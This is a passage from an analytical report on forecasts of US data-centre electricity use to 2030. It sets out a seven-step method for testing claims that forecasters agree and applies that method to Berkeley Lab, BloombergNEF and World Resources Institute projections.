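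Those who think this time is different point to what companies have already built. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Kamiya and Coroamă, who also document the earlier exaggerations, found that the total electricity use of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose from about 35 TWh in 2018 to over 110 TWh in 2023. This evidence comes largely from the companies' own reports of past use, so it doesn't depend on forecasts. In 1999, by contrast, the alarming claims were wrong even about how much electricity computers were already using.

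Researchers used bottom-up models to help show that earlier claims were exaggerated, but they now project rapid growth using similar models. Koomey co-wrote both the 2016 Berkeley report, which forecast almost no growth, and the 2024 one, which projected that data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The disagreement is therefore about how much data centres will grow, not whether they will. Nvidia paid for a 2025 report that Koomey co-wrote, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), and he disclosed funding from Amazon, AMD and Microsoft for other projects. These companies benefit from expectations of AI growth, but also from reassurance that it won't strain the grid, so the funding doesn't suggest a bias in either direction.

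Total US electricity use can grow slowly while data centres' use grows very fast, because data centres started from less than 5% of the total. This weakens one of the sceptics' statistics, Koomey's point that total use grew by only 2.4% in 2025. That growth was about 98 TWh, and by Berkeley's estimates data centres added 42 TWh, more than 40% of the increase.

Smith (2025) explains in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a presentation of Berkeley's findings, that forecasts three to four years ahead can draw on chip orders and construction, while longer ones are much more speculative. Similarly, Thomas Wilson of EPRI says in Marshall (2026), *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, that even a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to change electricity use much before 2028.

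By that reasoning, a forecast for 2028 deserves more confidence than one for 2030, and BloombergNEF's 194 GW for 2035 deserves little. The 2035 figure includes many data centres that nobody has started to build and chips that nobody has designed, so a break in the trend could make it as inaccurate as the forecasts of 1970 and 2015.

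## How can a claim that forecasters agree be tested?

Agreement among forecasters has been only weak evidence of accuracy, so planners should check the basis for any claim that forecasts agree. The check has seven steps, most of which require only published reports. Three recent claims about US data centres in 2030 illustrate it. Berkeley Lab is right that other forecasters expect strong growth, but those forecasters disagree about how much. BloombergNEF says its forecast is in the middle of the others, which is probably true, but the middle of the range has moved quickly. The World Resources Institute found many estimates between 300 and 400 TWh, but most of the main forecasts published since are higher.

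### Seven steps

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. State the exact quantity, region and year | "Data-centre demand" can mean electricity use, IT load or grid connections |
| 2. List the forecasts behind the claim and look for others it leaves out | A writer can create agreement by choosing which forecasts to mention |
| 3. Convert them to one unit | Numbers can match or differ only because of their definitions |
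| 4. Trace each forecast's inputs and group those with a common source | Two forecasts that use the same data are not two separate pieces of evidence |
| 5. Compare the spread within groups with the gaps between groups | Agreement means more if it extends beyond forecasters who share a source |
| 6. Check dates and earlier versions | An old forecast can match a new one by accident |
| 7. Restate the claim with its range, effective number of forecasts and dissenters | Readers can then see how much agreement is left |

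Many claims fail at step 2 because they cite "most analysts" or "independent forecasts" without naming them. For example, *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* says "independent international forecasts" support its projection, but its calculation uses only one, from the IEA.

Grouping forecasters by data source can change the combined forecast as well as the confidence in it. Suppose five forecasters use the same chip data and predict 590, 595, 600, 605 and 610 TWh, while a sixth uses a list of planned data centres and predicts 800 TWh. A journalist could report that five of the six forecasters expect about 600 TWh. The mean of all six forecasts is 633 TWh, but the mean of the two groups' averages is 700 TWh. If the sixth forecaster had predicted 610 TWh instead, the agreement would be much stronger, because two kinds of data would support it.

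The real forecasts for US electricity use in 2030 look different:

| Group | Forecasts | Spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from equipment and use IDC's data | IEA 425 TWh, Berkeley 649 TWh | 224 TWh | 537 TWh |
| Start from data centres | EPRI's middle scenario 575 TWh, BloombergNEF about 600 TWh, S&P about 800 TWh | 225 TWh | 658 TWh |

The last three figures are conversions from earlier in the report, and S&P's is the lowest plausible one. The two group averages are only 121 TWh apart, which is less than the spread of forecasts within each group.

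Step 7 requires the correlation between the forecasters' errors (rho), which nobody knows, so it is best to calculate the effective number with both a low and a high value of rho. If both results lead to the same decision, the planner doesn't need a better estimate of rho.

### When is a consensus evidence?

People can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders should rely on a consensus only if shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. They therefore need to rule out other explanations. The group may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a broken watch. A bias or misleading evidence may have led everyone to the same mistake. The members may also have hidden their disagreements. Miller's example of hidden disagreement is a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National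 Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists disagreed about safe doses but presented a united front, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the expertise.

Miller gives three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation. A consensus can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | Question for data-centre forecasts | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
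| Shared standards | Do the forecasters define their terms in the same way and accept the same kinds of evidence? | Mostly, if the reports give definitions |
| Varied evidence | Do chip sales, project lists and satellite images point to the same number? | Partly, because much of the data is private |
| Social diversity | Do people with different employers, funders and interests agree? | Partly, because funding isn't always public |

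Varied evidence may not be enough without social diversity. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller imagines tobacco companies funding several types of study, all of which find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that diversity isn't essential and that more rigorous ways of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose. But a reader who can't inspect IDC's data on data centres has little chance of assessing it rigorously, so it makes sense to look at who the forecasters are too.

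Diverse forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Aviezer Tucker argued that knowledge is the best explanation when a large group agrees freely and its members share no bias or interest. But Miller and Miriam Solomon have both argued that people can reach the same view for different bad reasons. This could easily happen with data centres, because utilities, developers and chip companies have different interests that all favour high forecasts.

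Under Helen Longino's account, readers can also look at whether forecasters invite criticism and respond to it. Smith and colleagues held a workshop at an industry conference in October 2025 to get comments on Berkeley's assumptions. After experts told them they had overestimated how busy the servers answering users' requests would be, they halved that assumption.

Philosophers developed these conditions mainly for scientific theories. A consensus forecast for 2030 could meet all of them and still be wrong, because something may happen that no evidence available today could reveal.

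### Berkeley Lab: other forecasts "corroborated" strong growth

Smith and colleagues write that many industry projections since Berkeley's December 2024 report have "generally corroborated the expectation of significant growth". They name three outside forecasts for 2030, from McKinsey, the IEA and EPRI. The McKinsey forecast is from November 2024, a month before the Berkeley report, so it can't count as later support.

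The other two do predict strong growth in US electricity use:

| Forecast | Use in 2030 compared with 2024 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, low scenario | 2.0 times | 12% |
| IEA | 2.3 times | 15% |
| Berkeley, reference case | 3.4 times | 22% |
| EPRI, high scenario | 4.1 times | 27% |

The claim is therefore correct about the direction, and the evidence for it is reasonably varied, because EPRI counts data-centre projects while the IEA and Berkeley count equipment. But "significant growth" is a weak test of agreement, because EPRI's low and high scenarios both meet it despite differing by 410 TWh, more than twice what US data centres used in 2024. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* similarly observes that credible organisations can agree on rapid growth and still reach very different figures for 2030.

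The main dissent is also about size. London Economics International (2025) argues that the world's chip supply can't meet projections of US data-centre load, but even if that's right, use could still double.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement, describing EPRI's range as wide and the IEA's forecast as substantially lower than theirs. But quoting only the word "corroborated" could suggest that other forecasters had confirmed the 649 TWh figure. It would be more precise to say that forecasts based on equipment and those based on project lists both show US data-centre electricity use at least doubling between 2024 and 2030, but that their estimates for 2030 range from two to four times the 2024 level.

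### BloombergNEF: a forecast in the middle

According to Utility Dive, BloombergNEF's analysts described their forecast of 118 GW as relatively conservative and in the middle of outside estimates, which span about 100 GW. This describes where the forecast ranks among the estimates, not how close together they are. Their range is almost as large as the forecast itself, so the forecasters hardly agree.

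The article names only one of the outside estimates of capacity in 2030, S&P's, at more than 180 GW. If S&P's 183 GW is the highest, the lowest must be about 83 GW, and 118 GW is about a third of the way up. But S&P counts grid power, and the article doesn't explain what the others count. Converting to electricity use allows a fairer comparison with the IEA (425 TWh), EPRI's middle scenario (575), Berkeley (649) and S&P (about 800):

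| If 118 GW means | Electricity use | Rank among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | about 520 TWh | Second lowest |
| Whole-facility power | about 600 TWh | Middle |
| IT capacity | about 710 TWh | Second highest |

BloombergNEF also expects data centres to use around 12% of US electricity in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). That is about 560 TWh using EPRI's implied total for all US electricity and 660 TWh using Berkeley's. Only the whole-facility figure falls between these totals, so BloombergNEF's forecast is probably in the middle.

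However, the middle has moved quickly:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | US capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | June 2025 | 117 GW |
| S&P Global | September 2025 | 134 GW |
| BloombergNEF | December 2025 | 78 GW |
| S&P Global | April 2026 | 183 GW |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 118 GW |

BloombergNEF's latest forecast of 118 GW almost matches S&P's June 2025 forecast of 117 GW, but S&P has since raised its forecast by 66 GW. BloombergNEF's December forecast would now be below every outside estimate, only seven months after publication.

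Forecasts based on project lists are also likely to be wrong in the same direction, because a few very large projects make up much of the planned capacity. The American Public Power Association reported that nearly a quarter of the roughly 150 projects BloombergNEF had added in the year before its December forecast were larger than 500 MW. By the summer, BloombergNEF's list had more than 70 projects of at least 1 GW. If developers delayed many of these, the forecasts that count them would all be too high.

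### World Resources Institute: a cluster at 300 to 400 TWh

In 2025 the World Resources Institute reported that projections of US data-centre electricity use through 2030 ranged from 200 to more than 1,050 TWh a year, with the highest from Boston Consulting Group, but that many were between 300 and 400 TWh. The article doesn't name those projections or say how many there were.

It also gives Berkeley's earlier range of 325 to 580 TWh as a projection for 2030, but that range was for 2028. This makes the cluster look better supported than it was. The middle of Berkeley's range was about 450 TWh, which implies that electricity use would probably pass 400 TWh by 2028.

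Some of the estimates may have shared a source. EPRI's 2024 report drew partly on McKinsey, as Jefferies did. EPRI's scenarios with 10% and 15% yearly growth give about 295 and 403 TWh in 2030, close to the two ends of the cluster.

To see how much the cluster could tell a planner, suppose that it had nine estimates. Spread between 300 and 400 TWh, they would typically have a standard deviation of about 34 TWh. That spread leaves out any shared error, so the uncertainty of their average depends on rho:

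| Assumed rho | Effective number | Typical error of the average | 95% range around 350 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 16 TWh | 320–380 TWh |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 43 TWh | 265–435 TWh |

A planner who assumes the low correlation would almost rule out the IEA's 425 TWh, but under the high one it is plausible and she should prepare for it. Neither range comes close to Berkeley's 649 TWh. Rho would have to be above 0.95 for the range to include it, and the nine estimates would then carry barely more information than one. So if Berkeley is right, the forecasters in the cluster shared almost all of their error.

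Berkeley could be wrong instead, and data from the next few years will help to show whether it is. In its reference case, US data centres use 22% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and a further 29% more in 2026, reaching about 300 TWh, the bottom of the cluster. If this is correct, growth would have to slow to less than 4% a year for use to be 350 TWh in 2030.

The institute could accurately say that many estimates published by 2025 put US use in 2030 at 300 to 400 TWh. It should add that these estimates together may be only as informative as one or two independent forecasts, and that Boston Consulting Group expected far more use. It should also say that EPRI's 2026 range, 380 to 790 TWh, overlaps with these estimates only at its lower end, and that Berkeley's, 521 to 843 TWh, doesn't overlap at all.

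### Could any consensus be dismissed this way?

Someone who dislikes a forecast can always suggest a higher rho or an undiscovered common source. If no evidence could count against that suggestion, the test would be useless. A critic should therefore say in advance which findings would show that the agreement is well founded.

The best evidence that forecasters agree is that separate methods using separate data produce the same number. For example, Kamiya and Coroamă's estimate for the world's data centres in 2023 based on operators' own records matched their estimates based on published studies. A critic who still rejected this consensus would have to explain why the companies' figures and the models were wrong by the same amount.

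The 2030 forecasts are a weaker example. Berkeley's reference case puts data centres at 11.8% of US electricity and BloombergNEF puts them at around 12%, although one starts from chips and the other from projects. The percentages look closer than the forecasts are, because the two may use different totals for US electricity. Even so, BloombergNEF's percentage implies 560 to 660 TWh, which is at most about 14% below Berkeley's 649 TWh.

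A well-founded consensus should also hold when any one source is removed. The median of the five forecasts for 2030 is about 600 TWh, and it stays at about that level without the two that use IDC's data. Without the three that start from data centres, it falls by about 10%, to 537 TWh. The median therefore doesn't depend heavily on one data supplier, although the individual forecasts range from 425 to about 800 TWh.

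Agreement between two forecasts is more convincing if their parts match as well as their totals, because two models can reach the same total through errors that cancel out. Smith and colleagues compared the relative electricity needs of servers, storage and networking in their model with Omdia's estimates and found them very similar. However, Omdia also supplied some of the model's other inputs, so the two sets of estimates may not be fully independent.

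Dissenting forecasts also need to be checked for shared sources. The World Resources Institute and Utility Dive both report that planned US data centres would need 90% of the world's chips, but these are not independent warnings, because both articles cite the same calculation by London Economics.

Forecasts can be accurate even when their effective number is low. If nine forecasters copy an accurate source, all nine will be accurate. A planner who discovers the copying should treat the nine as one forecast and judge it by the source's data and record.
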